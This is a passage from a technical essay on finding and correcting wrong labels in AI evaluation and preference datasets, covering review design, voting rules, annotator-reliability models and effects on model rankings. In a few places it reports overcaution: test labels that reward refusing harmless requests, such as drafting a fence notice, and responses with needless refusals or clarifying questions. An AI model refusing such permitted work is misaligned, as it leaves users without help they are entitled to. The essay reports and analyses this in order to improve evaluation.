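The bias, 2en, grows with the number of true losses, so this kind of review inflates the results of the worst updates most. An update with 50 true gains and 50 true losses is no better overall than the old version. Without any review, the test correctly shows no change on average. After a flawless review of the negative flips, the update appears to gain 1.5 points. On 2,000 pairs with the same rates, there would be 115 positive flips and 85 negative ones, a statistically significant improvement under McNemar's test.

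The obvious remedy is to review both kinds of flip, which in the example means 100 items instead of 29. A team that can't review them all can review a random half of each kind and double the number of overturned labels to estimate the total. Wrong labels on pairs that didn't flip can wait if the only aim is to compare the two versions, because correcting them changes both scores by the same amount.

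### Random controls and blind review

A team that also wants to know how many labels are wrong needs to review some unflagged items. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Experts checked 934 images that confident learning had flagged and 1,000 random images that it hadn't. They found label errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Flagged images were therefore 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled, but 89% of all images were unflagged, so confident learning had missed roughly three quarters of the errors. Including the unflagged sample raised the estimate of the overall error rate from 6% to about 20%.

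Controls also show whether reviewers are too quick to overturn labels. In the 1,000-pair example, reviewers should overturn 41% of the negative flips but only about 15% of randomly chosen pairs. If they overturn 40% of the random pairs, either the test has far more wrong labels than the team thought or the reviewers are rejecting correct ones.

The medical audit included 60 randomly chosen questions that every model had answered correctly, and the auditor agreed with the answer key on all of them. This is reassuring, but with only 60 questions, the true error rate in that group could still be as high as 5%. The audit also can't reliably detect mistakes that the auditor shares with the tested models.

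Reviewers should not know which answer helps the new version. If they review both kinds of flip but excuse two of the real regressions, the gain in the example rises from 6.0 to 6.4 points. When the responses are fixed, the team should hide the stored label and which response each version preferred. When the versions write fresh responses, the team should hide which version wrote each response and shuffle the order. It should also mix suspects and controls in one list, since a reviewer who knows an item is a suspect will expect to find something wrong.

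The medical audit did most of this. It shuffled the groups together and hid the models' answers. The auditor chose its own answer before rating the key, but it could see the key from the start, which may have influenced its choice.

### Do the models just share a taste?

Strong models may reject a label because they all prefer the same kind of response, a more basic objection that blind review and controls don't address. Suppose 30% of careful people prefer the short answer to the question about gold and silver necklaces, and every strong model prefers the long one. If one person labels each such pair, 30% of the labels will favour the short answer. Taking the majority of three people only lowers this to 22%. The models will reject all of these labels, even though none of them is an annotation error.

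There is some evidence for such shared tastes. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 recent models. They found that LLM judges still prefer longer answers, though less strongly than before, and now favour their own writing more strongly.

The suspect labels that Land and Bikel found also cluster where taste matters. The highest rate was in the hard chat section of RM-Bench, where 112 of 349 pairs (32%) had a positive Δℓ. RM-Bench creates the worse response in its chat pairs by inserting factual errors into a good one. In one common design, the response labelled as better is also short and the flawed one is detailed. Land and Bikel suggest that being brief can make a response worse than the inserted error does, and sometimes it surely does. But someone who cares most about accuracy could reasonably keep the label. Zhang and colleagues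 found that length was the most common cause of disagreement among the human annotators they studied.

The method's measure of ability adds to the problem. A model's θ reflects how often it agrees with labels on other items, so on preference tests a "strong" model is partly one that shares the typical annotator's taste. Relative to their own averages, reward models in Land and Bikel's panel did better on preference tests than on factual ones, which suggests that a single scale mixes at least two abilities.

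The objection is much weaker for factual tests, where people can check the answers and have often found the models right. Even for preferences, some suspect labels are plainly bad, like the one on Japanese etiquette. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top suspect labels by hand, they noticed the opposite bias in GPT-5.4's verdicts. It sometimes upheld a label when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

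Models' shared taste is a good reason not to let them relabel a preference test, but their list is still worth reviewing. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, whereas automatic relabelling could remove a legitimate minority view from the test without anyone noticing. The list can also miss errors. If models prefer long, confident answers, they won't flag a label that wrongly favours one, and only the random controls are likely to catch it.

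The pet prompt could easily produce a false alarm. LLM judges tend to choose compliance when people are split between complying and refusing, so a stored label that favours the refusal would probably rank high among the labels flagged as suspect. If new annotators then give good reasons for both choices, the pair is contested rather than mislabelled.

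## Adjudication: who decides, and by what rule

Once a team has a list of suspect labels, it has to choose who will judge them and what rule will turn the votes into new labels. The rule can matter as much as the judges, because different rules applied to the same votes can leave very different numbers of negative flips.

### Three lexicographers and a fixed rule

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) document every step of one such review in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They corrected a test in which a model reads a sentence and chooses the sense of a marked word from those listed in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Like preference pairs, the items in the corrected test, lexEN, have fixed options that often differ only slightly, although most words have more than two senses.

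The original test had 4,917 items, and another team had already corrected it once. Having three professionals check every item would have cost too much, so Philippov and colleagues ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and flagged an item when at least six of them disagreed with its label. This flagged 363 items, and a threshold of five would have added 59 more.

Three lexicographers then judged every suspect. They saw the sentence in context and all the senses WordNet lists for the word, with definitions and examples. They did not see the existing label, which models had disputed it, or each other's choices. Each picked the best sense or gave one of three reasons why they couldn't: no listed sense fitted, the list couldn't express the distinction, or the sentence itself was defective. They had to choose one sense even when two were close, and could select several only if a competent reader couldn't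 tell which one the author meant.

The team set the decision rule before applying it. If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, that sense became the label, whether or not it matched the old one. If at least two couldn't answer, or no two agreed on a sense, the team removed the item.

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Kept: all three chose the same sense | 124 |
| Kept: two of the three chose the same sense | 183 |
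| Removed: at least two couldn't answer | 27 |
| Removed: no two agreed on a sense | 29 |
| Total | 363 |

The label changed on 211 of the 307 items that the team kept. In one, a sentence about companies bidding for "fields", the old label meant enclosed farmland, but all three lexicographers chose the sense that covers oil fields. The team removed a sentence about politicians who should stay "mute", which none of the lexicographers could label because WordNet lists only the medical sense of the word.

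The team released the result as a fixed version with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Any later corrections will appear as a new version, and the first will stay available. The release includes each lexicographer's votes and comments, so anyone who prefers a different rule can apply it to the same votes.

### How much a two-to-one vote proves

Most of the kept items had a two-to-one vote, and some of those votes are weak evidence for changing a label. One sentence describes members of Congress winning "local" benefits for their constituencies. The old label marked the word as referring to town or city government, and one lexicographer agreed. The other two lexicographers took it to mean belonging to a particular place, so the label was changed under the rule. But if the old label counts as one person's opinion, the vote was tied two to two.

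The rule would be weaker still for preference pairs. Three reviewers who must each pick one of two responses always produce a majority, so the rule would never find that they disagree too much to settle the label. Suppose 60% of qualified people prefer response A. A random panel of three would choose B with probability

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.35,

and a panel of five would still choose it 32% of the time. If the rule required all three to agree, panels would choose B only 6% of the time and A 22% of the time, leaving the other 72% unresolved. That seems a better result for a pair that divides people 60 to 40.

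Philippov and colleagues admit another weakness. To make long lists of senses easier to read, their tool highlighted those marked as plausible in the earlier annotation or by the models. It didn't show which source had suggested which sense, and the instructions said that a highlight was not a hint. The highlights may still have influenced the lexicographers, but the team did not measure this. GPT-5.5's answers match 190 of the 211 new labels, so most corrections probably went to a highlighted sense. That could mean that GPT-5.5 was usually right or that the highlights swayed the lexicographers. Re-reviewing a sample without highlights would help separate these explanations, but the team has not yet done so.

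One of the three lexicographers co-authored the paper. Changing a label required two of the three to agree, which limits the co-author's influence.

### Two verdicts on the same coding tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had previously recommended. In each task, a model must add a feature to real software, and hidden tests determine whether the solution works. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

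On one track, AI agents investigated each task with access to the software, so they could run the tests and study nearby code. The agents made several independent passes, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. This track found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

On the other track, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the instructions, the tests and a reference solution before using the filter's analysis, and sent disagreements for further review. They found 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

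The largest difference was in tests that checked too little and so could pass incomplete solutions. Engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% on the agent track. Such tests can hide a regression by passing a bad solution. Two other common faults, overly strict tests and instructions that omit a requirement, can cause a good solution to be counted as a negative flip.

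OpenAI takes the gap as a sign that the agent track was conservative. The engineers may also have been too ready to find fault. "Not broken" was not the most common human label for any of the 286 tasks, perhaps because the filter was very accurate or because the reviewers expected problems. Neither track reviewed any of the other 445 tasks, so there were no controls to show which explanation is right.

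OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It would probably have made the same decision using either track. Judging a particular flip is harder, because the two tracks' verdicts must differ on at least 49 tasks. A developer who could choose between the tracks after seeing the results could excuse more failures by choosing the engineers' verdicts.

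### A reviewer who defends the old answer

The medical audit in *From Small to Large* made it harder to overturn a label. After Claude Opus 5.5 had flagged doubtful answer keys, a second reviewer tried to defend each one, and a flag stood only if the defender also rejected the key. Of 136 flags, 125 survived:

| Questions | Checked | Flagged | Flag stood | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally good | Question ambiguous or flawed |
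|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 68 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models got right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 keys were wrong or outdated. For the other 100 questions, the audit found no single better answer, so correcting the key would not have solved the problem.

The study instead recalculated the scores after removing all 125 questions. Every model gained two to three points, and the only change in ranking shows that deletion can favour one model over another. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had been tied at 86.83%, with 2,671 correct answers each. Their new scores of 89.87% and 89.56% imply that Flash had matched the published key on 19 of the deleted questions and Pro on 28. Pro fell behind because it lost more credit, although neither model had changed an answer.

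A defender is useful because it looks for reasons to keep the old label, and an auditor searching for errors may overlook them. But this defender rejected only 11 flags, and the audit relied on models, with no clinician to settle the disputes. Researchers could test a defender by planting false objections to sound labels and counting how many it rejects. For preference labels, a successful defence would often show only that the old choice was reasonable, which may leave the pair contested.

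### Letting reviewers discuss

Reviewers can also talk through their disagreements. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) rechecked labels for whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two authors independently judged 222 examples in shuffled order, without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. They then discussed the examples they disagreed on.

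Their agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that allows more than two raters, rose from 0.486 to 0.851. The number of examples they disagreed on fell from about 54 to about 15. As with the revised labels in *DeliChess*, the higher figures don't measure independent agreement.

The direction of the changes is better evidence that the discussion helped. In 69.3% of them, a reviewer moved from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because the other reviewer had spotted a contradiction. Someone who has missed a wrong date can check it once a colleague points it out. Preference reviewers can settle factual claims about the responses in the same way, but when they differ only in taste, the more persistent person may win. Storing the pre-discussion votes keeps a record of the original split.

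Nahum and colleagues also had three crowdworkers label each of 400 examples. Of the examples all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and corrected labels. The workers had missed small contradictions, and adding votes from equally hurried people would probably not have fixed this.

### Estimating who is reliable

When many people have labelled overlapping sets of items, a statistical model can weight their votes. The standard method dates from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It assumes that every item has an unobserved true answer. It estimates those answers, giving more weight to reliable annotators, then re-estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they gave those answers. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

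Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build this into the training of a language model. Let η be an annotator's reliability, meaning the share of their labels that are correct. Let p be the probability, according to the model in training, that the response the annotator chose is really better. The probability that the label is correct is then

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)),

and the annotator's new reliability is the average of w over all their labels. If η is 0.9 and the model has no opinion (p = 0.5), w is 0.9. If the model strongly favours the other response (p = 0.02), w falls to 0.16, and training now pushes mostly towards the response that the annotator rejected.

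RE-PO can therefore work even when each pair has only one label, but it relies on the model's own judgment to decide which labels to trust. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers annotators' true reliability if the model already matches the true preferences, and they warn that a badly misaligned model could make it trust the wrong labels. Using RE-PO to train a Llama 3 model on MultiPref raised its win rate from 39.3% to 44.4%. An LLM judge picked the winners, so the result doesn't show that the annotators whose labels RE-PO discounted were wrong.

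Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose a related method called RGPO for pairs that several people have judged. It estimates how often each annotator says "A", "B" or "tie" when each of these is the true answer, and drops pairs whose most likely answer is a tie. It also gives split votes less weight in training. The weight depends on

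s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

where P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one side, leaving out ties. With equally reliable annotators, s is 1 for a five-to-nothing vote and 0.03 for a three-to-two vote. A further formula, ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), turns s into the final weight, with λ controlling how sharply the weight rises. Since s is never negative, the weight never falls below one half. Even an evenly split pair still trains the model towards one side unless the method treats it as a tie.

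### How a consistent minority becomes "unreliable"

Suppose five people label ten pairs of responses, and all agree on six. In each of the other four, both responses are good but one is longer. Three people always choose the longer response and two choose the shorter one.

Take a simple version of the Dawid–Skene method in which each person has a single reliability score, starting at 0.8. The method is 99.9% confident in the unanimous answers. For the four split pairs, its confidence in the longer response is

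(0.8³ × 0.2²) / (0.8³ × 0.2² + 0.2³ × 0.8²) = 0.80.

The new reliability scores are the average confidence in each person's choices:

people who prefer longer responses: (6 × 0.999 + 4 × 0.80) / 10 = 0.92

people who prefer shorter responses: (6 × 0.999 + 4 × 0.20) / 10 = 0.68

With these scores, confidence in the longer responses rises from 80% to 99.7% without any new votes. After further rounds, the majority's reliability is about 100% and the minority's is 60%. If the team had hired three people who like short answers and two who like long ones, the scores would be reversed.

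Someone who judged two of the ten pairs carefully and tossed a coin for the other eight would also score about 60% on average, so the score alone can't distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual taste. The pattern of their answers can help. In the example, the two minority annotators agree with each other on every pair and disagree with the majority only when length is at issue, whereas the coin-tosser's disagreements would be scattered.

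RGPO's second stage would keep some of the disagreement. With reliabilities of 1.0 and 0.6, it would treat the split pairs as 71 to 29 instead of 60 to 40, and give them less weight than unanimous pairs. Huang and colleagues call the inferred preference a statistical estimate rather than a single objectively correct answer, but the method still trains the model towards it.

Reliability scores are sensible when most disagreement comes from carelessness, but much riskier for preference data if Zhang and colleagues are right that most disagreements there reflect individual taste. A team could still use low scores to decide whose work to check first, then ask those annotators for their reasons before discounting their votes.

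### What to do with a lasting split

The methods differ most on items where disagreement remains at the end:

| Method | What happens to a lasting split |
|---|---|
| lexEN (Philippov and colleagues) | The majority's sense becomes the label; the item goes if no two reviewers agree |
| Medical audit (*From Small to Large*) | Questions with a second defensible answer drop out of the recalculated scores |
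| RE-PO (Cao and colleagues) | The label stays, with a weight that can reverse its effect |
| RGPO (Huang and colleagues) | The likelier side becomes the label, with less weight; likely ties drop out |

VariErr's self-validation instead keeps every label that at least one of its authors still stands behind.

The rule for settling disputed labels can change the apparent size of an improvement. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of 40 pairs in a 1,000-pair test, and an update flips the model's preference on all 40. The model switches to the more popular response on 30 pairs and to the less popular one on 10. If the team uses the majority's choice as the label, the test records a net gain of 20 pairs, or 2.0 points. If the team deletes the pairs, the gain disappears. If the team keeps the split and credits each response with the share of people who prefer it, each flip changes the score by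 only 0.2 of a pair, and the net gain is 4 pairs, or 0.4 points.

Forcing a label is reasonable if the team has to ship one behaviour and has decided whose preferences count. The team should then describe the result as agreement with the majority, because a large minority prefers many of the "wrong" answers. Deleting disputed pairs avoids rewarding either side, but it also removes the subjects people disagree on, so the test would not detect an updated model that refused every contested request. Keeping the split preserves the most information, but it requires enough votes per pair to estimate the shares, and three votes can't distinguish a 60–40 split from an 80–20 one.

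Some splits disappear when reviewers answer a less detailed question. The three lexicographers gave the same answer on 35.5% of the 363 lexEN items, and on 63.1% after the team merged closely related senses. Merging options always makes agreement easier, so Philippov and colleagues compared the result with 1,000 random mergers of the same size. The random mergers raised Fleiss' kappa by 0.093 on average, and the real one raised it by 0.203. The lexicographers had often agreed on the broad meaning and differed over a fine distinction. Similarly, two annotators who choose "slightly better" and "much better" agree about which response wins, and a test that uses only the winner can count them as agreeing.

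### What to fix before seeing the results

Suppose three reviewers each judge the 29 negative flips from the earlier 1,000-pair example, and vote as follows:

| Votes | Negative flips |
|---|---|
| 3–0 for the new version's choice | 8 |
| 2–1 for the new version's choice | 7 |
| 2–1 for the old label | 5 |
| 3–0 for the old label | 9 |

Under a majority rule, 15 flips count as corrections and 14 remain apparent regressions. If only a unanimous vote can overturn a label, 21 remain. If the team deletes every split item, 9 remain. A developer who picks the rule after counting the votes can more than halve the number of apparent regressions without influencing any reviewer.

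The team should therefore write down at least these choices before anyone knows how they affect the new model:

- which items the reviewers will judge, including positive flips and random controls
- who will review them, and which version of the policy they will apply
- what they will see, and whether they must record a judgment before reading anyone's analysis
- which answers they can give, including "both are reasonable" and "I can't tell"
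- how many votes it takes to change a label, and who settles escalated cases
- what happens to items that remain split, and whether they still count in the total.

A dated record with a published hash lets outsiders check that nobody has edited these choices since. It can't prove that the team made them before seeing the results, so it helps if someone outside the team holds the new version's scores until the review is over.

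Reviewers will sometimes find a gap in the instructions. On the pet prompt, for example, they may need to know whether holding a dog back by its collar counts as physical punishment. Whoever answers should not know which response the new version chose. The team should then apply the answer to every similar item, including those already judged, and publish the counts under both the original and amended instructions.

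## What happens to scores when labels are corrected

Once reviewers have settled on new labels, a team can measure how much the old ones distorted its results by rescoring the models' stored answers against the corrected labels. Because the answers are the same both times, any change in a score comes from the labels. If the team ran the models again, random variation and any changes to the surrounding software could also affect the scores.

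Correcting labels changes a model's score by the share of verdicts that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong, as with a model update. Suppose reviewers reverse 100 labels in a 1,000-pair preference test, and a model prefers the newly favoured response on 70 of those pairs. Those 70 verdicts become right and the other 30 become wrong, so the model's score rises by 4 percentage points.

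### An audit of HH-RLHF's test labels

Song and colleagues did this with the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF. To find suspect labels, they asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which response in each pair was better, and recorded the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. They then repeated the question 15 times, each time adding one of the 15 most similar conversations and its label to the prompt as an example. They averaged the change in log probability and compared it with the changes for those similar conversations.

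The team flagged the 450 pairs where the label's probability rose or fell most sharply. A sharp fall suggests that the label conflicts with how annotators labelled similar conversations. A sharp rise usually means that the model initially gave the label a very low probability, which left more room for an example to raise it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each suspect pair with the similar pair that had lowered its label's probability the most. Its instructions were to report an error only if a label was objectively wrong, and to leave close calls alone.

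In one suspect pair, a user who has had a few drinks but thinks they are fine asks whether they can drive. One response suggests trying to drive first as a test. The other advises against driving if the user feels drunk, and offers to call an Uber. The stored label marks the test-drive response as better. In the comparison pair, someone asks for help to cheat their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the label marks the refusal as better. Gemini classified the first label as wrong, and few people would disagree.

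Gemini confirmed 191 errors, some of them in comparison pairs. It judged 142 of the labels to be backwards, and chose neither label in the other 49 cases, which were all comparison pairs. Song and colleagues repaired the test by flipping the 142 labels and removing the 49 pairs.

A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on HH-RLHF's original training labels scored 68.45% on the original test set and 69.18% on the repaired one. The repair reversed the labels on 142 pairs. The model agreed with the new label on 98 of them and the old label on 44, a net gain of 54 correct answers. This accounts for most of the rise, and the rest comes from removing 49 pairs on which the model had scored below its overall accuracy.

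A rise of 0.7 points is small, but the audit may have missed most of the errors. Gemini also judged a random sample of test pairs and found the label at fault on 18.4% of them, compared with 31.5% of the suspect pairs. If 18.4% of the whole test is mislabelled, there are about 1,570 wrong labels, and the audit found only one in eight. Alternatively, Gemini may be wrongly rejecting too many labels.

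Three models rejected the stored label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, but the right control for that rate is the suspects that Gemini cleared. The same models rejected the label on 53% to 61% of those, compared with 35% to 39% of all test pairs. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how the team chose the suspects, since its filter selects many labels that language models reject. Gemini's verdict still adds information, because each model rejected confirmed errors at least 18 points more often than cleared suspects.

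### How far the arbitrators agreed

The audit's main weakness is that language models made all the decisions. Song and colleagues had two more models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, judge the same comparisons, and any two of the three arbitrators agreed on only 60% to 68% of them. All three agreed that 38 labels were wrong. Reversing only those labels could change any model's score by at most 0.44 points.

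The three arbitrators' agreement is weaker than it looks, because much of it could be due to chance. Gemini found an error in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. If they had picked at random at these rates, they would all have agreed on 33% of comparisons. All three actually agreed on 48%, which corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.21.

The three arbitrators, Claude, Llama and Gemini, must often disagree about which labels are wrong. Song and colleagues suggest that they differ mainly in how strict they are about calling a label wrong. But if strictness were the only difference, every error Claude found would also be on Llama's and Gemini's lists, and all three would agree on about 87% of comparisons, which is more than they do.

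Some of this is probably disagreement about taste. When the team grouped the errors that Gemini found in the training data, one group consisted of cases where the chosen response asked an unnecessary clarifying question or refused a safe request. Another included preachy or condescending responses. People could easily disagree about whether a question was unnecessary or a warning was preachy, and the audit did not ask new human annotators for their judgments.

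Requiring all three arbitrators to agree gives a safer but much shorter list of errors. The drink-driving pair doesn't need three arbitrators, but when one response in a pair is only a little preachy, a split among the arbitrators is a good reason to treat the label as contested.

### Retraining on repaired labels

Correcting labels in the training data, rather than the test, can change the model itself and not just its score. Song and colleagues ran the same audit on the training pairs, with Gemini as the only arbitrator. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different versions of the data using direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

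For the repaired version, they reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs, out of about 160,500. Another version skipped the arbitrator and deleted 8,344 suspects. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the response that the test labels as better:

| Test labels | Trained on original labels | Trained with suspects deleted | Trained on repaired labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (8,535 usable pairs) | 68.45% | 68.79% | 68.96% |
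| Repaired (8,486 pairs) | 69.18% | 69.71% | 69.77% |
| Reversed labels only (142 pairs) | 69.01% | 72.54% | 70.42% |

If the first column is an old model and the last is its update, the update gets 44 more pairs right on the original test and 50 more on the repaired one. So the wrong labels that the audit found had hidden very little of the improvement. The three models rank in the same order on both tests.

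Song and colleagues highlight a gain of 3.5 points on the pairs with reversed labels, but that is only five pairs out of 142. The gain came from deleting suspect pairs from the training data. The model trained on repaired labels got two more of the 142 pairs right than the original model. A second run with repaired labels, on an earlier version of the training software, got five more right but gained only 0.3 points on the whole repaired test.

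A replication with more runs gives better evidence, and it suggests that repairing the training labels helps a little. The team took one partly trained model and finished its training five times on the original data and five times on the repaired data. All five repaired runs beat all five original runs on the reversed labels, averaging 71.9% compared with 68.3% (p = 0.008). On the whole repaired test, their average advantage was 0.15 points.

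The model trained on the original data also failed to learn many of the labels that Gemini rejected. Late in training, it favoured the labelled response on 41% of those pairs, compared with 71% of a sample of unflagged pairs. This shows that the rejected labels conflict with patterns in the rest of the data, but they are not necessarily errors, because a consistent minority who liked shorter answers would also produce labels that are hard for the model to learn.

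Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a similar conflict to decide which labels to reverse automatically. A language model labels every pair first, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by

r(chosen response) − r(rejected response),

where r is the reward model's score. A strongly negative difference means that the reward model prefers the rejected response even though it trained on the opposite label. The method reverses the most negative labels without asking anyone, sends people the next group to label, and repeats the process with a new reward model.

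Xu and colleagues report that this method matched fully human labelling on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, another preference dataset, with 6% to 7% of the human work. But they measure success by agreement with the datasets' existing human labels. If HH-RLHF's annotators favoured the test drive, a method that reproduces their choice gets credit for it. Automatic reversal can also erase reasonable minority choices.

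### One set of answers, three sets of labels

The HH-RLHF audit changed under 2% of the labels it tested. Rescoring had much larger effects in the word-sense test from the last section, lexEN, whose new labels came from a majority vote of three lexicographers. Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers to 4,861 items against the original labels, an earlier team's corrections, and their own:

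| System | Original labels (2017) | First correction (2022) | lexEN (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.2% | 88.1% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.8% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

SANDWiCH and ConSeC are specialised systems built for this task, and the others are general language models. SANDWiCH ranks first on the original labels. It falls to sixth after the first correction and stays there, although none of its answers changed.

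GPT-5.5's score rises by 10.2 points, so about 70% of its apparent errors on the original test disappear. Some of the corrections involve fine distinctions between senses. One sentence mentions talks over "the past week", and the old label was the sense that means seven days starting on a Sunday. All three lexicographers chose the sense that covers any seven consecutive days. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses and scored the answers again, GPT-5.5's rise shrank to 4.0 points. More than half of the original rise therefore depended on distinctions that many readers would not notice.

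The changes on individual items show why the systems' scores moved so differently. When the labels changed from the 2022 version to lexEN, GPT-5.5 went from wrong to right on 190 items and from right to wrong on 5. ConSeC gained 113 and lost 79. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the specialised systems share many of the mistakes in the old labels. The systems probably learned them from training data with similar mistakes.

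GPT-5.5's figures also reflect how the team chose what to review, since the lexicographers saw only labels that most GPT-5.5 variants had disputed. If GPT-5.5 made the same mistake as the old label, its answer still counted as correct. The review could therefore raise its score a lot but lower it very little.

Among the top models, GPT-5.5 was 0.3 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 2022 labels and 0.7 points ahead on lexEN. The choice of items could explain a swing of only one point. Each set of labels has a different leader among these three models, but Philippov and colleagues found no reliable difference between them on lexEN after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

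The choice of items can't explain the whole rise, though. Gemini didn't help choose the suspect items, and it gained 2.8 points in the same step. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the team had picked those items, gained 3.3. (Claude Opus 4.8 supplied 6% of Fable's answers, on items that a safety filter had blocked.) Models from different companies can still share mistakes, but the general pattern doesn't depend on GPT-5.5.

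Philippov and colleagues also checked the 4,554 items that no lexicographer had reviewed. Models from five other families unanimously rejected the label on only 16 of them. The test therefore probably has few remaining wrong labels that strong models would all reject, but this check can't find ones that the models agree with.

### When the ranking changes

Suppose two models take a preference test in which a share e of the labels is wrong. Let s be the first model's lead on the correctly labelled pairs. Let m be its lead on the mislabelled pairs, counted against the corrected labels. Then

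lead on the old labels = (1 − e)s − em

lead on the corrected labels = (1 − e)s + em.

If label errors affect both models equally, m equals s. The old labels then shrink the lead by the same factor of 1 − 2e as before, and correcting them does not change which model ranks higher.

The order can change if the first model has learned the annotators' mistakes. Say it leads by 1 point on the correctly labelled pairs but trails by 10 points on the mislabelled ones:

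| Share of labels wrong | Lead on old labels | Lead on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 10% | 1.9 points | −0.1 points |

As the labels get worse, the first model's apparent lead grows while its real lead disappears. The ranking changes once about 9% of the labels are wrong.

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues rescored 34 image classifiers on ImageNet after correcting the labels that crowdworkers could agree on and dropping the disputed images. The overall ranking hardly changed. But on the relabeled images alone, the models that scored highest with the original labels scored lowest with the corrected ones. Larger models had learned more of the systematic mistakes in the data.

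The ranking didn't change because only 1,428 of the 50,000 images had corrected labels, too few to affect it. Northcutt and colleagues then increased the share of originally mislabelled images in the test. After a 6% increase, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50, a larger model of the same type. A ranking that holds on one test may therefore change on a test with more errors.

Corrections can also reverse a ranking when two models score almost the same on the correctly labelled items, because a few corrected labels then decide which model comes first. In the medical audit, removing disputed questions was enough to separate two tied models. Such a reversal is usually weak evidence of which model is better, and a paired test such as McNemar's will often find no reliable difference either before or after the correction.

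### A test with errors in 42% of its problems

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a far higher error rate than ImageNet. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the rankings stayed similar, while scores rose across the board. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

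When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. On that basis, it estimated that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The later audit found about four times the assumed error rate, so models may have failed some of those problems only because the problems were faulty.

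Some corrections to a test like this require running the models again because regrading their stored answers isn't enough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two repairs from January 2026. In one problem the automatic grader was at fault, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and found that five OpenAI models had been right. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the stored answers were to a different question. Epoch had to run the models again, and only two got the corrected problem right. It reran only models that had scored above 10% on that set, which gave weaker models no chance to gain the point.

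A change in score after a problem is rewritten can therefore come from the new wording or a fresh attempt, as well as from the new answer. Likewise, with preference data, a team can rescore the old choices after reversing a label, but it needs new responses and new labels if it rewrites a vague prompt.

FrontierMath's ranking probably survived because its answers are open-ended. A model is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key, so an error there usually lowers the score of every model that solves the problem and raises no model's score. For example, suppose two models can solve 90% and 60% of the problems. If 42% of the answer keys are wrong and no model ever matches a wrong key, they score 52% and 35%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still leads by 17 points.

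Wrong labels distort scores much more on preference tests, because they also reward the worse response. If the same two models choose the better response on 90% and 60% of pairs, and 42% of the labels are wrong at random, they score 56% and 52%. The real lead of 30 points shrinks to less than 5, and on a test with only 338 pairs, chance could easily put the worse model first.

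## How regression tests and training preserve old labeling errors

Correcting a test's labels changes the scores of existing models, but leaving the labels uncorrected can also affect which models a developer releases and how it trains the next ones.

In one pair from RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about their shared fence. One response declines and suggests a lawyer. The other offers a template, says that it isn't legal advice, and also suggests a lawyer. The label marks the refusal as better. Refusals are usually the preferred responses in this part of the test, which makes sense for harmful requests, but this request is harmless. Land and Bikel checked the pair by hand and classified the label as wrong.

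Suppose a developer's current reward model prefers the refusal, perhaps because it learned from similar labels, and the test counts this as correct. A better successor prefers the template, so the test records a negative flip. If the developer rejects the successor, or trains it to prefer the refusal again, the model in use still has the old mistake. That model is also the baseline for the next update, so the test will record another negative flip if that update corrects the mistake.

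### A limit on negative flips

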